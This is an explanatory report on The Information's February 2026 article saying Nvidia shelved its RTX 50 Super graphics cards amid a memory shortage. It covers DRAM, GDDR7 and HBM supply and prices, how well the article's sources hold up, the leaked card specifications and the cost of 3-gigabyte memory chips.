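# The Information's February 2026 report that Nvidia shelved the RTX 50 Super graphics cards

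## Gaming graphics cards and the memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Nvidia is an American chip designer that first grew by selling graphics chips to PC gamers, and became far larger by selling related chips to companies that train and run artificial intelligence. Both products need memory chips, which have been in short supply worldwide since the second half of 2025. On 5 February 2026 The Information, a subscription news site covering the technology business, reported that Nvidia would release no new gaming graphics chip that year. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, summarised the article a day later. Its summary, *NVIDIA Reportedly Plans No New Gaming GPU in 2026 Amid Memory Tightness* (2026), attributes the decision to a deepening memory shortage that pushed Nvidia to put its AI chips first.

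### What a graphics card is and who builds it

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is the chip that draws a game's images. To run a game smoothly on a 4K screen, it must calculate the colour of about 8.3 million pixels some sixty times a second. A computer's main processor has a few fast cores that work through long, varied chains of instructions, while a GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that do the same calculation on many pixels at once. Running a modern AI model mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers, which can be divided among many units just as well. Nvidia can therefore draw on the same family of designs for its gaming GPUs and its AI accelerators, the data-centre chips that train and run AI models.

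A graphics card is a finished product that plugs into a PC and includes a GPU, memory, a circuit board and a cooler. The card's memory is called VRAM (video random-access memory) and is measured in gigabytes. It holds data the GPU needs quick access to, such as the shapes in a scene, their textures and the unfinished frame. If a game needs more memory than the card has, data must come from the PC's main memory over a much slower connection, and the picture stutters. Buyers cannot add VRAM later because the manufacturer solders it to the board, so they consider a card's memory as well as its speed.

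Nvidia owns no chip factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes its current gaming GPUs, and Nvidia sells most of them to board partners (also called AIB partners, for "add-in board"). These are companies such as Asus, Gigabyte and MSI, which design the boards and coolers and sell the cards under their own names. Nvidia also sells a few cards itself under the Founders Edition label. A board partner can fit a bigger cooler or run the chip slightly faster than standard, but Nvidia decides which GPUs exist, when they go on sale and how much memory goes with them. Nvidia has also usually supplied the VRAM together with the GPU, an arrangement PC Gamer mentions in *Nvidia reportedly won't release any new RTX graphics cards this year*. In a shortage, the job of finding memory therefore falls first to Nvidia.

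### Generations and "Super" cards

In a card name such as GeForce RTX 5070, GeForce is Nvidia's gaming brand, and RTX marks cards with circuits for ray tracing, which simulates how light travels through a scene. The "50" is the generation and the "70" is the card's rank within it, so a 5060 is cheaper and a 5090 is more expensive. "Ti" after the number means a faster variant.

Each generation has its own chip design, which Nvidia names after a scientist or mathematician. The RTX 20 cards arrived in September 2018, the RTX 30 cards in September 2020, the RTX 40 cards in October 2022 and the RTX 50 cards, on the Blackwell design, in January 2025. The generations have come a little over two years apart. The press calls the next one the RTX 60 series and expects it to use a design named Rubin.

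A "Super" refresh is an upgrade partway through a generation. Nvidia keeps the same design but enables more of a chip's arithmetic units or moves up to a larger chip from the same family. Sometimes it adds VRAM, and sometimes the main change is the price. The first refresh of an RTX generation came in July 2019, about ten months after the RTX 20 series began, and included the RTX 2060 Super, which had 8 gigabytes of VRAM where the 2060 had 6. The second came in January 2024, fifteen months into the RTX 40 series. Its RTX 4070 Ti Super went from 12 gigabytes to 16, while the RTX 4080 Super was barely faster than the 4080 but launched at $999, $200 less. Nvidia released no desktop Super cards for the RTX 30 series, filling it out with Ti models instead. Buyers in 2025 therefore had decent reason to expect RTX 50 Super cards, but no guarantee.

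### DRAM, GDDR7 and HBM

DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, is the working memory of nearly every computer. It stores each bit as an electric charge on a microscopic capacitor. It is called "dynamic" because the charge leaks away and the chip has to keep rewriting it. Each bit needs only one capacitor and one transistor, so a great many fit on a chip. Manufacturers use this cell in several types of memory. DDR5 is the current standard for PCs and servers, and LPDDR is a low-power version for phones. GDDR7 and HBM matter most for Nvidia.

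RTX 50 cards use GDDR7 graphics memory. Each memory chip connects to the GPU over a 32-bit path, so the width of the GPU's memory connection normally determines how many chips a card carries. The RTX 5070 has a 192-bit connection and therefore six chips. GDDR7 chips hold 2 or 3 gigabytes each, so the same GPU can have either 12 or 18 gigabytes of memory. The plans for the Super cards relied on the 3-gigabyte chips.

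HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is used in the largest AI accelerators. Manufacturers stack four to sixteen layers of DRAM on a controlling chip, connect them vertically through the silicon, and place the stack right beside the processor. Each stack has 1,024 data connections, or 2,048 in the newest version, HBM4, compared with 32 for a GDDR7 chip. A single stack can therefore move more than a trillion bytes a second, which AI models need because they repeatedly read enormous quantities of numbers. HBM is harder to make and far more expensive. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3e cost over four times as much as DDR5, according to the TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). Some of Nvidia's professional and AI cards use GDDR7 instead.

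All these products compete for factory space, which very few companies have. *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), from the electronics trade site Evertiq, uses TrendForce data to report each company's share of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix took 37.8% and 28.7%, and the American company Micron took 20.6%, for a combined 87%. The next largest, China's CXMT, had about 9%, according to figures from another research firm, Counterpoint, reported in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

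Memory makers cannot increase production quickly, even with more money. A new DRAM factory needs a cleanroom, hundreds of specialised machines with long waiting lists, and months of adjustment before enough of the chips on each silicon wafer work. The companies were also wary of building because a glut in 2023 had left all three losing money on memory. In the meantime, they can get more bits from each wafer by moving existing lines to finer manufacturing processes, or they can convert lines from one product to another, which leaves less memory for buyers of the original product.

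TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in July 2026 that new factories for all three companies were coming online. But Counterpoint does not expect the main additions to start production until 2028, and Samsung told investors in October that it expected the shortage to last through 2028, because building plants and installing equipment takes time. 권 (2026), in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*, reported for the Korean site iNews24 that SK Hynix's DRAM and HBM output was effectively sold out to 2029, counting both signed contracts and those still under negotiation. Samsung and SK Hynix benefit when customers believe memory will stay scarce, so their forecasts deserve some caution, but Counterpoint sells no memory and its date for the new factories also suggests a long shortage.

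### How the shortage developed

Cloud companies that build data centres for AI, most of them American, are driving the shortage. Their purchases of HBM are part of the cause, because they left factories with less capacity for other products. By 2026, though, ordinary memory was in even shorter supply than HBM. Counterpoint found that HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026 but fell as a share of all DRAM revenue, because DDR revenue grew by 500%.

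Counterpoint attributes this to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by running other software. Much of that work happens on ordinary server processors, which use DDR5 or LPDDR memory. AI data centres used to have four GPUs for every ordinary processor, but the firm now puts the ratio at two to one and falling. Each of those processors in Nvidia's newest server racks also comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

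TrendForce's forecasts indicate how fast the market turned. They cover "conventional" DRAM, meaning everything except HBM, and track contract prices, which large buyers negotiate with memory makers monthly or quarterly. TrendForce first forecast a rise of 8–13% for the last quarter of 2025. On 29 October it raised that to 18–23%, citing data-centre expansion (*Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, 2025). A month later the forecast was 45–50%, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025).

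The shortage worsened in the first quarter of 2026. Three days before The Information published its article, TrendForce raised its forecast for that quarter's increase in conventional DRAM prices from 55–60% to 90–95%. It expected PC memory prices to more than double over the quarter, the steepest quarterly rise on record. Even the biggest PC makers, which had guaranteed allocations, were running down their stocks. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) also describes manufacturers switching production lines to DRAM from NAND flash, the storage memory in phones and solid-state drives. The latest forecasts for that quarter and the previous one imply that conventional DRAM cost between 2.75 and 2.9 times as much in early 2026 as in the summer of 2025.

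Those forecasts were made while buyers and sellers were still bargaining, and revenue is a useful check on them. TrendForce put DRAM industry revenue at $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $192.6 billion in the same quarter of 2026, 4.7 times as much. Counterpoint separately found almost the same growth, 369%. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* gives that figure alongside a rise in shipments of only about 4%, so almost all of the growth came from higher prices.

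The cloud companies could afford this for longer than anyone else. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) put memory at 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and forecast 68% for 2027, with total spending up by half. The forecast is hard to take at face value, because it implies that spending on everything other than memory, including buildings, power and AI chips, would fall by about 9% in 2027, in the middle of a construction boom. TrendForce has since trimmed its estimate of 2027 memory revenue.

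The shortage of graphics memory was slightly different, because supply was tight even though demand was not especially strong. A gaming card could therefore run short of memory even when few people were buying gaming cards. In July 2026 TrendForce observed that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, an Nvidia card for professional and server use, had not brought the expected wave of GDDR7 orders, and that weak laptop sales had cut demand further. Prices rose anyway because manufacturers were moving production lines to other products, according to DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). By October AI chips were the main source of demand for GDDR7, but output stayed limited because server memory was taking the advanced production lines that GDDR7 needs. Some PC brands were reconsidering the older GDDR6 to save money, just as its makers were winding it down,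 according to 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*.

### Prices in late 2026

Memory prices at the end of 2026 are at or near their highest ever, but rising much more slowly. In October, large buyers paid about $52 for a standard 16-gigabit (2-gigabyte) DDR5 chip. That was the tenth monthly record in a row and more than double the price at the end of 2025, according to 东方财富网's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026). At $26 a gigabyte, the 16 gigabytes on an RTX 5070 Ti would cost $416, more than half the card's launch price of $749 in early 2025. This shows only the rough scale of the problem, because the card uses GDDR7, which is priced separately, and Nvidia has its own contracts.

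The price gap between ordinary memory and HBM has also narrowed a great deal. The October price works out at $3.25 a gigabit. TrendForce's range for HBM4 in 2027 is $3 to $5.50 a gigabit, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). A memory maker no longer gives up much revenue per bit by switching a production line from HBM back to DDR5, and it has no obvious reason to make more graphics memory instead of either.

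TrendForce expects conventional DRAM prices to rise by 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026. It attributes the slower pace to long-term agreements, which now cap prices on nearly half of the volume that customers buy, and to PC and phone makers being close to the most they can pay. On the spot market, where smaller lots trade daily, the same DDR5 chip fell 0.7% to $60.33 on 27 November.

Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cited unnamed industry sources who expected deliveries from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% over the following two to three quarters, whereas TrendForce expects total shipments to grow. Both could be right if the cuts fall on customers outside the big server contracts, and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported that TrendForce thinks the supply of PC memory could decline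 in 2027. Revenue and shipment figures so far show no sign of a fall of up to half in the industry's total output.

TrendForce forecasts that memory price increases will slow from 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027 to 0–5% in each of the last two quarters. Counterpoint expects prices to settle around the middle of the year. Neither company forecasts a return to the prices of summer 2025.

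## What the report said and who its sources were

The Information published *Nvidia to Delay New Gaming Chip Due to Memory Chip Shortage* on Thursday, 5 February 2026. Wayne Ma and Qianer Liu, who had already written about Nvidia together, wrote the article. Newsquawk sent traders the news at 14:01 that day in a short three-point alert, *NVIDIA (NVDA) to delay new gaming chip due to memory chip shortage* (2026).

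Only the opening of the article is available without a subscription to The Information. In it, Ma and Liu attribute the news that Nvidia will release no new gaming chip in 2026 to "two people with direct knowledge of the matter", and add that this would be the first year in three decades without one.

Much of the paywalled text is still public because other sites quoted or summarized it. The longest passages are in OC3D's *Nvidia delays next-gen RTX 60 series GPUs to 2028, report claims* and Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 60 reportedly delayed until 2028*. Both hardware sites took them from Reddit, as did HotHardware's *NVIDIA May Push Back Launch Of RTX 50 Super* (2026), so their word-for-word agreement does little to confirm the text. Two other sources provide better evidence. The financial blog ZeroHedge quoted one of the passages in the same words, in a post that Awesome Capital (2026)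 copied in full, and TrendForce's summary matches the Reddit text on the main points. A same-day news flash, GMT8 Press' *Nvidia delays the release of new gaming chips* (2026), also records which claims had two sources and which had one.

### The claims and the sourcing of each

| Claim | Sourcing in the article | Outlets that carry the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia will release no new gaming chip in 2026 | Two people with direct knowledge | The Information (public opening) |
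| Nvidia had scheduled an update of the RTX 50 line for 2026, code-named Kicker, and had finished the design | The same two people | OC3D, Club386 |
| In December 2025 managers told employees and suppliers of a delay to Kicker and gave no new date | Apparently the same two people | OC3D, Club386, HotHardware |
| Nvidia is cutting production of the RTX 50 series | One of the two | Awesome Capital, GMT8 Press, PC Gamer |
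| Nvidia first planned to begin mass production of the RTX 60 series at the end of 2027 | One of the two | Awesome Capital, OC3D, Club386 |
| The RTX 60 series will now come later | No separate source | Awesome Capital, OC3D, Club386 |

The headline claim largely follows from the one about Kicker. Ma and Liu explain that Nvidia usually releases a major redesign every other year and a smaller update in the years between. A smaller update was due in 2026, so without Kicker there was nothing left to release. They also use "new graphics chip" loosely. In the leaked specifications that Club386 printed, two of the three expected Super cards have the same number of arithmetic units as the cards they would replace, and the main change is more memory.

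The article's first sentence goes further than what managers reportedly announced in December. The managers gave no new timeline, so the cards could still have arrived in the autumn of 2026. The published passages don't show whether the two people knew more than the December message contained or Ma and Liu drew the conclusion themselves.

None of those passages uses the name "Super" either, and HotHardware had not seen the code name Kicker before. The press took Kicker to mean the RTX 50 Super cards because it was described as an incremental update of the RTX 50 line, with more memory, due in 2026. No other known product fits that description, so the press is very probably right. However, the names and specifications that outlets printed beside the story came from older leaks.

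The RTX 60 claim has the weakest support. Ma and Liu write that the delay "will also push back the release" of the next generation, which they call "likely" the RTX 60 series. The attribution, "according to one of the people," comes only at the end of the next sentence, after the original date. The source may have reported both the original date and the delay, or may have given only the date, with the reporters reasoning that a late refresh means a late successor. In that case the delay would be a guess rather than inside information, though a fair one, since Nvidia would want to sell a refresh for some time before replacing it.

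### "One reason"

The headline and opening sentence mention only the memory shortage as a cause. The wording further down, behind the paywall, is more careful. According to the two people, Nvidia's managers said "one reason" was the shortage, which had raised prices, together with the need to give the AI business priority for memory.

That sentence combines several problems that would end in different ways. If Nvidia could not get enough GDDR7, the cards could come out as soon as supply recovered. If the memory was available but made the cards too expensive, a fall in memory prices would be enough. But if Nvidia had the memory and preferred to use it in AI products, the delay could last as long as those products earned more from each gigabyte.

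"One reason" also implies that there were others. The published passages don't include them, but several outlets suggested some. HotHardware thought Nvidia might feel little pressure to release faster cards because AMD, its main rival in gaming GPUs, had not seriously challenged its top models. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 “SUPER” GPU Delay Linked To 3 Factors* reported the same idea from industry sources, alongside AI demand and the cost of DRAM. This is a plausible part of the explanation, since Nvidia risks little by waiting when competition is weak, but neither outlet had evidence that Nvidia's managers gave it as a reason.

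The reason also reached readers indirectly. Managers explained the decision to employees and suppliers, and two people described that explanation to Ma and Liu, who summarised it. The two people could know what the managers had said, but may not have known why they made the decision. A memory shortage is a convenient explanation to give suppliers, because it doesn't reflect badly on the product or the demand for it. But price data for early 2026 show that the shortage was real, so there are no strong grounds for doubting that it was the main reason.

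Ma and Liu cautioned that Nvidia might yet move its gaming schedule forward again, according to Bonifield (2026) in The Verge's *Nvidia's RTX 50-series Super refresh is delayed*. Most outlets left out this caveat, and some made the claim stronger. For example, heise online's *Nvidia Graphics Cards* described the refresh as "scrapped" for 2026. Because the design was reportedly finished, Nvidia could have revived the cards without starting again, though it would still have had to secure the memory and give its board partners time to build them.

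### What the article left out

Ma and Liu didn't say how large the cut in RTX 50 production was. TechRadar's *Nvidia might not have any new gaming GPUs in 2026* (2026) pointed this out and guessed that the cut must be large enough to be worth reporting. The article's word, "slashing", suggests the same, but it could describe a cut of 15% or 40%, two figures from earlier leaks that were circulating at the time. The published passages also leave out when the cut began and whether it affected every model.

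The sources also did not give a new date for the RTX 60 series, as HotHardware and TechRadar noted. The outlets inferred the year 2028, which appeared in many headlines. If production was due to start at the end of 2027 and has slipped, it must start in 2028 or later. Tom's Hardware's *Report claims Nvidia will not be releasing any new RTX gaming GPUs* (2026) marked this as an inference with the word "likely", whereas heise online attributed the date to The Information.

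The arithmetic is correct, but it may make the reported change look bigger than it is, because cards reach shops some time after mass production begins. Club386 took the original plan to mean a launch around January 2028, at CES, the technology trade show in Las Vegas. If so, gamers would have waited until 2028 even under the original plan, and the article reported a further delay of unknown length.

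Other outlets misreported the delay. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia won't release new gaming GPU for 'first year in three decades'* (2026) said the delay had pushed mass production to the end of 2027, which was the date before the delay. ZeroHedge wrote that Nvidia would not release the RTX 60 series in 2026 because HBM was scarce, but nobody had expected that series in 2026, and Nvidia's current gaming cards use GDDR7. A few lines later, ZeroHedge's post quoted a passage from The Information's article that gave the correct date.

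### Chinese users of gaming GPUs

Ma and Liu also argued that the decision would disappoint others besides gamers. The United States restricts exports of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China. According to TrendForce, the article said that Chinese universities, technology start-ups and the technology units of state-owned companies increasingly rely on Nvidia's latest gaming GPUs to train and run AI models. TrendForce's summary includes no source or numbers for this, so it is unclear how many such users there are or how much of their work they do on gaming cards.

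The substitution makes technical sense and helps explain why these users would care about a refresh that offered mostly extra memory. A model runs well on a card only if its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, fit in VRAM. In a common format each parameter takes two bytes, so a 16-gigabyte card can hold at most about 8 billion parameters, and the 24 gigabytes expected on the RTX 5080 Super would hold about 12 billion, before allowing for working space. Users can compress the parameters to fit larger models, or split a model across several cards, though gaming cards exchange data with one another much more slowly than AI accelerators do.

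US export controls have also covered some gaming cards. In October 2023, the US announced rules that restricted sales to China of the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's fastest gaming card, and Nvidia responded with a slower version for that market, the RTX 4090 D. Chinese buyers therefore already lacked full access to "the latest gaming GPUs" before memory ran short.

### How far anonymous sources can be trusted

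By newsroom convention, a person with "direct knowledge" took part in the events or saw the documents. The reporters know the person's identity and can judge whether that person was in a position to know. Readers have to rely on that judgement. They can't tell whether Ma and Liu's two sources worked for Nvidia or for a supplier, or what either stood to gain by talking.

A second source is useful mainly for catching the first one's mistakes, and is less useful if both learned the same thing in the same way. That is quite possible here, since managers reportedly informed both employees and suppliers. Accounts from two people who received the December message would be good evidence that Nvidia sent it, but much weaker evidence of what Nvidia would do ten months later, which the company itself may not have known. A surprise launch in the autumn would therefore not have shown that the December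 decision never happened.

TweakTown's *NVIDIA told AIB partners it has NOT canceled RTX 50 SUPER plans* relayed a statement from BenchLife, a Taiwanese hardware site, that no board partner had received design information for the Super cards as of November 2025. The design could still have been finished by then, because Nvidia completes its own work before it briefs the companies that build the cards. But if BenchLife was right, an employee of a board partner would have been unlikely to know it was finished. This is a slight hint that the sources worked at Nvidia or one of its parts suppliers.

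Other outlets' coverage added no evidence because it repeated The Information's claims without checking them, even though The FPS Review's *No New RTX Gaming GPUs in 2026* described the story as "corroborated by multiple secondary sources". TechRadar made the better argument that a leaker on X with a good reputation had already predicted a year without new gaming GPUs, so two separate reports pointed the same way. That makes the story somewhat more likely to be true, although the leaker could also have been passing on what Nvidia had told its suppliers.

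The reporters' earlier work suggests that they were in a position to find such people. Ma reports from Hong Kong after ten years with Dow Jones Newswires and The Wall Street Journal in Singapore, Beijing and Hong Kong, according to his profile at The Information. His articles there cover Apple's suppliers, export controls on chips and the problems Nvidia and its large customers had with Blackwell. One exclusive was titled "How Apple Developed an Nvidia Allergy." Ma's record shows knowledge of the Asian supply chain, but the headlines alone don't show how accurate the stories were.

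A better test is The Information's August 2024 report that design flaws would delay Nvidia's coming AI chips by three months or more. That report also relied on two unnamed people, who helped produce the chip and its server hardware, according to *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024). In October 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that Blackwell had had a design flaw, which the company had since fixed. The Information had therefore learned of a serious production problem at Nvidia well before Huang discussed it publicly.

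The parallel is encouraging but not exact, because engineers can confirm a flaw in a chip, while the 2026 article mostly concerned plans, which managers can change. Liu and Phoebe Liu later reported in an exclusive, *Nvidia Weighs Radical Idea*, that Nvidia was considering putting less HBM than intended in Rubin Ultra, one of its future AI chips, because that memory was also scarce.

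## The RTX 50 Super cards

Nvidia has never publicly confirmed that an RTX 50 Super series exists (Club386, *Nvidia indefinitely delays GeForce RTX 50 Super series release, according to rumours*, 2026). Public information about the cards comes from leakers, most of them pseudonymous, and from unnamed people in the graphics card trade. Their accounts began in May 2025, almost nine months before The Information published its article. They have agreed closely on the cards' specifications but hardly at all on when the cards would go on sale.

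### The leaked specifications

Most of the published figures come from kopite7kimi, a leaker on X. On 20 May 2025 the leaker posted specifications for an RTX 5080 Super, which the hardware site Wccftech (2025) compared with those of the existing card. Specifications for the RTX 5070 Super followed on 29 June, according to PC Gamer's *Specs rumours for the Super versions of Nvidia's RTX 5070 cards* (2025), which credits the leaker with a very good record on early specifications. Temsamani's *Nvidia RTX 5070 Ti and other GPUs could get Super refresh* also reported an RTX 5070 Ti Super, citing the same leaker. Other sites have since reprinted these numbers, so the agreement between their tables is not additional evidence that the numbers are correct.

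The table below compares the leaked cards with the ones they would have upgraded. Nvidia calls its arithmetic units CUDA cores. The prices for the Super cards are rumours that TweakTown listed in November 2025.

| Card | CUDA cores | VRAM | Memory bandwidth | Board power | Launch | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | 6,144 | 12 GB | 672 GB/s | 250 W | 5 March 2025 | $549 |
| RTX 5070 Super | 6,400 | 18 GB | 672 GB/s | 275 W | none | $549–599 (rumoured) |
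| RTX 5070 Ti | 8,960 | 16 GB | 896 GB/s | 300 W | 20 February 2025 | $749 |
| RTX 5070 Ti Super | 8,960 | 24 GB | 896 GB/s | 350 W | none | $749–799 (rumoured) |
| RTX 5080 | 10,752 | 16 GB | 960 GB/s | 360 W | 30 January 2025 | $999 |
| RTX 5080 Super | 10,752 | 24 GB | 1,024 GB/s | 415 W | none | $999–1,199 (rumoured) |

Apart from memory, the changes are small. The RTX 5080 already uses every core on its chip, the GB203, and Temsamani noted that Nvidia could add more only by switching to the GB202, the larger chip in the RTX 5090. The RTX 5070 Ti uses the GB203 with a sixth of its cores switched off. Nvidia could have enabled more of them in the Super version but, according to kopite7kimi, chose not to. The RTX 5070 Super would gain the last 4% of the cores on its own chip.

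Wccftech expected the RTX 5080 Super to run games about 5% faster than the RTX 5080. Six months later, TweakTown relayed higher estimates of 9–16% for that card, 7–11% for the RTX 5070 Ti Super and 8–12% for the RTX 5070 Super. Those gains are possible but look generous. The RTX 5070 Ti Super has the same cores and memory speed as the card it would replace, so any gain would have to come from running the chip faster on an extra 50 watts. Nobody has published a test of any of the three cards.

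### The expected launch date

Kopite7kimi gave no launch date. Wccftech guessed late 2025 or CES in January 2026, although board partners had not yet discussed the cards, even at Computex, the computer trade show in Taipei. Temsamani also picked CES, which was a sensible guess because Nvidia had announced the RTX 40 Super cards there two years earlier. When people later described the cards as delayed, they were often comparing against a date that outlets had estimated themselves.

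Rumours became more specific in the autumn, with some pointing to December 2025. A leak in late September then suggested a delay, with an announcement at CES and speculation about sales in the first three months of 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *After missing CES, don't expect the Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPU series* (2026).

Uniko's Hardware, an account on X, was the first to report a cancellation, in early November. It blamed an extreme shortage of 3-gigabyte GDDR7 chips. Ganti (2025) covered the claim on 7 November in *GeForce RTX 50 Super refresh reportedly scrapped*. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 SUPER GPUs Rumored To Be Delayed* treated the same rumour as a postponement. Within days MEGAsizeGPU, another leaker on X, said that Nvidia had moved the cards from the first quarter of 2026 to the third. The hardware site HKEPC reported that Nvidia had told its board partners the same.

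BenchLife rejected both versions. It argued that talk of cancellation or postponement was "just nonsense", in the machine translation that TweakTown quoted, because no partner had received any design information. That goes a little too far, since Nvidia could have changed an internal schedule before sharing it, but it is a fair warning that the partners knew little.

TechSpot (2026) reported that on 5 January 2026 Nvidia's GeForce account on X advertised that evening's CES presentation with the note "No new GPUs will be announced". NVIDIA's list of its gaming news from the show, *GeForce @ CES 2026* (2026), covers DLSS 4.5, software that uses AI to sharpen images and generate extra frames, and a new kind of gaming monitor. It also mentions new RTX 50 graphics cards from partners, but these were existing GPUs with new boards and coolers. The absence of the Super cards ruled out only a January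 launch. By then, the leakers who still believed in the cards expected them in the third quarter.

A few days later, a post appeared on Board Channels, a Chinese forum for the graphics card trade where many hardware leaks begin. According to the post, Nvidia had told board partners that the Super cards were on hold indefinitely. The graphics card news site VideoCardz reported it, and Notebookcheck's *RTX 50 Super GPUs may be delayed indefinitely* (2026) relayed it on 9 January. TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 50 SUPER Series 'delayed indefinitely' as NVIDIA informs its partners* (2026) called "delayed indefinitely" company-speak for "cancelled", but that was the site's own interpretation.

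Club386 reasoned that Nvidia must have spoken to its partners before CES. That would be around the time of the December message described by The Information's two sources, which also announced a delay with no new date. The forum post appeared four weeks before The Information's article, so it cannot have been based on that article. The post therefore gives the article some support, though both accounts may come from a single message from Nvidia.

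### Why the cards needed 3-gigabyte chips

The RTX 5080's 256-bit memory connection has room for eight memory chips. Eight 2-gigabyte chips make 16 gigabytes, and eight 3-gigabyte chips make 24. Nvidia can swap one kind of chip for the other without redesigning the GPU or widening its memory connection. It had already done so with the laptop RTX 5090, which has a 256-bit connection and 24 gigabytes of memory, as Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5080 Super rumored with 24GB of memory* pointed out in May 2025.

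The other ways of adding memory are clumsier. A wider memory connection requires a different GPU. Nvidia can also put chips on both sides of the board, with each pair sharing one 32-bit path, as it does on the 16-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti. On an RTX 5080, that would take sixteen chips and a new board, and it would double the memory to 32 gigabytes instead of the planned 24.

The refresh therefore depended on 3-gigabyte memory chips. In TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 50 Super GPUs have reached board partners*, Nasir wrote that the series "loses its entire identity" without them. An RTX 5070 Ti Super with 16 gigabytes of memory would be an RTX 5070 Ti with a higher power limit.

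Other Nvidia products use the same memory chips. Wccftech suggested in November 2025 that Nvidia might be saving them for the laptop RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. An RTX PRO 6000 with the maximum 96 gigabytes of memory uses 32 chips, enough for four RTX 5080 Supers.

### What the extra memory would cost

In July 2026, VideoCardz's sources said a 3-gigabyte GDDR7 chip cost $60–70 and a 2-gigabyte chip about $20. TechSpot's *Nvidia may have RTX 5000 Super GPUs ready* (2026) repeated those figures. If price were proportional to capacity, the larger chip would cost about $30. The table shows what the reported prices would mean for each card.

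| Upgrade | Memory chips | Cost with 2 GB chips | Cost with 3 GB chips | Increase | Increase as a share of the existing card's launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 to 5070 Super | 6 | $120 | $360–420 | $240–300 | 44–55% |
| RTX 5070 Ti to 5070 Ti Super | 8 | $160 | $480–560 | $320–400 | 43–53% |
| RTX 5080 to 5080 Super | 8 | $160 | $480–560 | $320–400 | 32–40% |

Memory capacity would rise by half, but the memory would cost at least three times as much. The first 16 gigabytes on an RTX 5080 cost $10 each, and each of the 8 extra gigabytes would cost $40–50. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo*, gave a lower ratio, with the larger chip costing two to three times as much as the smaller one. Even at twice the price, eight of the larger chips would cost $320, double the present total.

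The prices rumoured in November 2025 were too low to cover this. An RTX 5070 Super or RTX 5070 Ti Super was to cost at most $50 more than the existing card, and an RTX 5080 Super at most $200 more. If the cards had sold at those prices in July 2026, some company in the supply chain would have had to absorb hundreds of dollars on each one. Buyers would probably have balked at the alternative, an RTX 5070 Ti Super that cost well over $1,000 and ran games slightly faster than a card launched at $749.

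It is less clear who would have taken the loss. TechSpot wrote that Nvidia has left board partners to find their own memory since 2025, so partners told to sell near the official price might prefer not to build Super cards. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5000 Super GPUs rumored to be ready* described the older arrangement, in which Nvidia supplies the memory with the GPU. Under that arrangement, Nvidia itself would have to choose between a thinner margin and a price few people would pay.

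The chip prices need some caution. They come from anonymous sources, and $20 for a 2-gigabyte chip looks low next to the roughly $52 that large buyers paid in October for a DDR5 chip of the same capacity. The $20 may be an older contract price set beside a current price for 3-gigabyte chips. If so, the true ratio is smaller than three to one, and the existing cards cost more to make than the table suggests. At VideoCardz's prices, sixteen 2-gigabyte chips would cost $320, so Nvidia could in principle give an RTX 5080 32 gigabytes for less than it would pay for 24 gigabytes of 3-gigabyte chips, not counting the extra cost of a more complicated board.

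### The leaks of June and July 2026

Four months after The Information's article, two leaks gave different dates for the cards. On 5 June Nasir (2026), in *Nvidia is reportedly still planning fabled RTX 50 Super series for 2026*, reported that the series was still due that year. The source was again MEGAsizeGPU, who said Nvidia had resumed work on the cards, according to the Chinese games site 3DM's *曝RTX 50 SUPER将延期！或转战明年CES 2027* (2026). Days later BenchLife reported that Nvidia was aiming for CES in January 2027 and that the date depended on the supply of 3-gigabyte chips. Hayton (2026), in *Nvidia's RTX 50 Super GPUs will allegedly show up in early 2027*, repeated the later date in English on 9 June and questioned how many players would still be waiting.

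The two dates may have been only weeks apart, since a launch "this year" could have meant December. Moore's Law Is Dead, a YouTube channel that publishes hardware leaks, gave a range that covered both, the last quarter of 2026 or the first of 2027, according to Notebookcheck (2026). But MEGAsizeGPU had twice pointed to a 2026 launch, first in the third quarter and then simply in 2026, and by early December no Super card had gone on sale. BenchLife's date had not yet arrived, and BenchLife had named the condition that could disrupt it.

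The June leaks also described a fourth model, an RTX 5060 with 12 gigabytes of memory instead of the existing card's 8. It would use four 3-gigabyte chips on a 128-bit connection. Schräer (2026), in *GeForce RTX 50 SUPER angeblich zur CES 2027*, noted that earlier rumours had not mentioned this model and that it was unclear whether Nvidia would call it a Super card or a new version of the RTX 5060.

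In July the RTX 5080 Super appeared in an online calculator from Seasonic, a power supply maker that had listed the other two Super cards since the previous September. This is weak evidence, because although Seasonic may have had information from Nvidia, it could also have copied the 415 watts it listed from kopite7kimi, who had published that figure a year earlier, to have its calculator ready for new cards.

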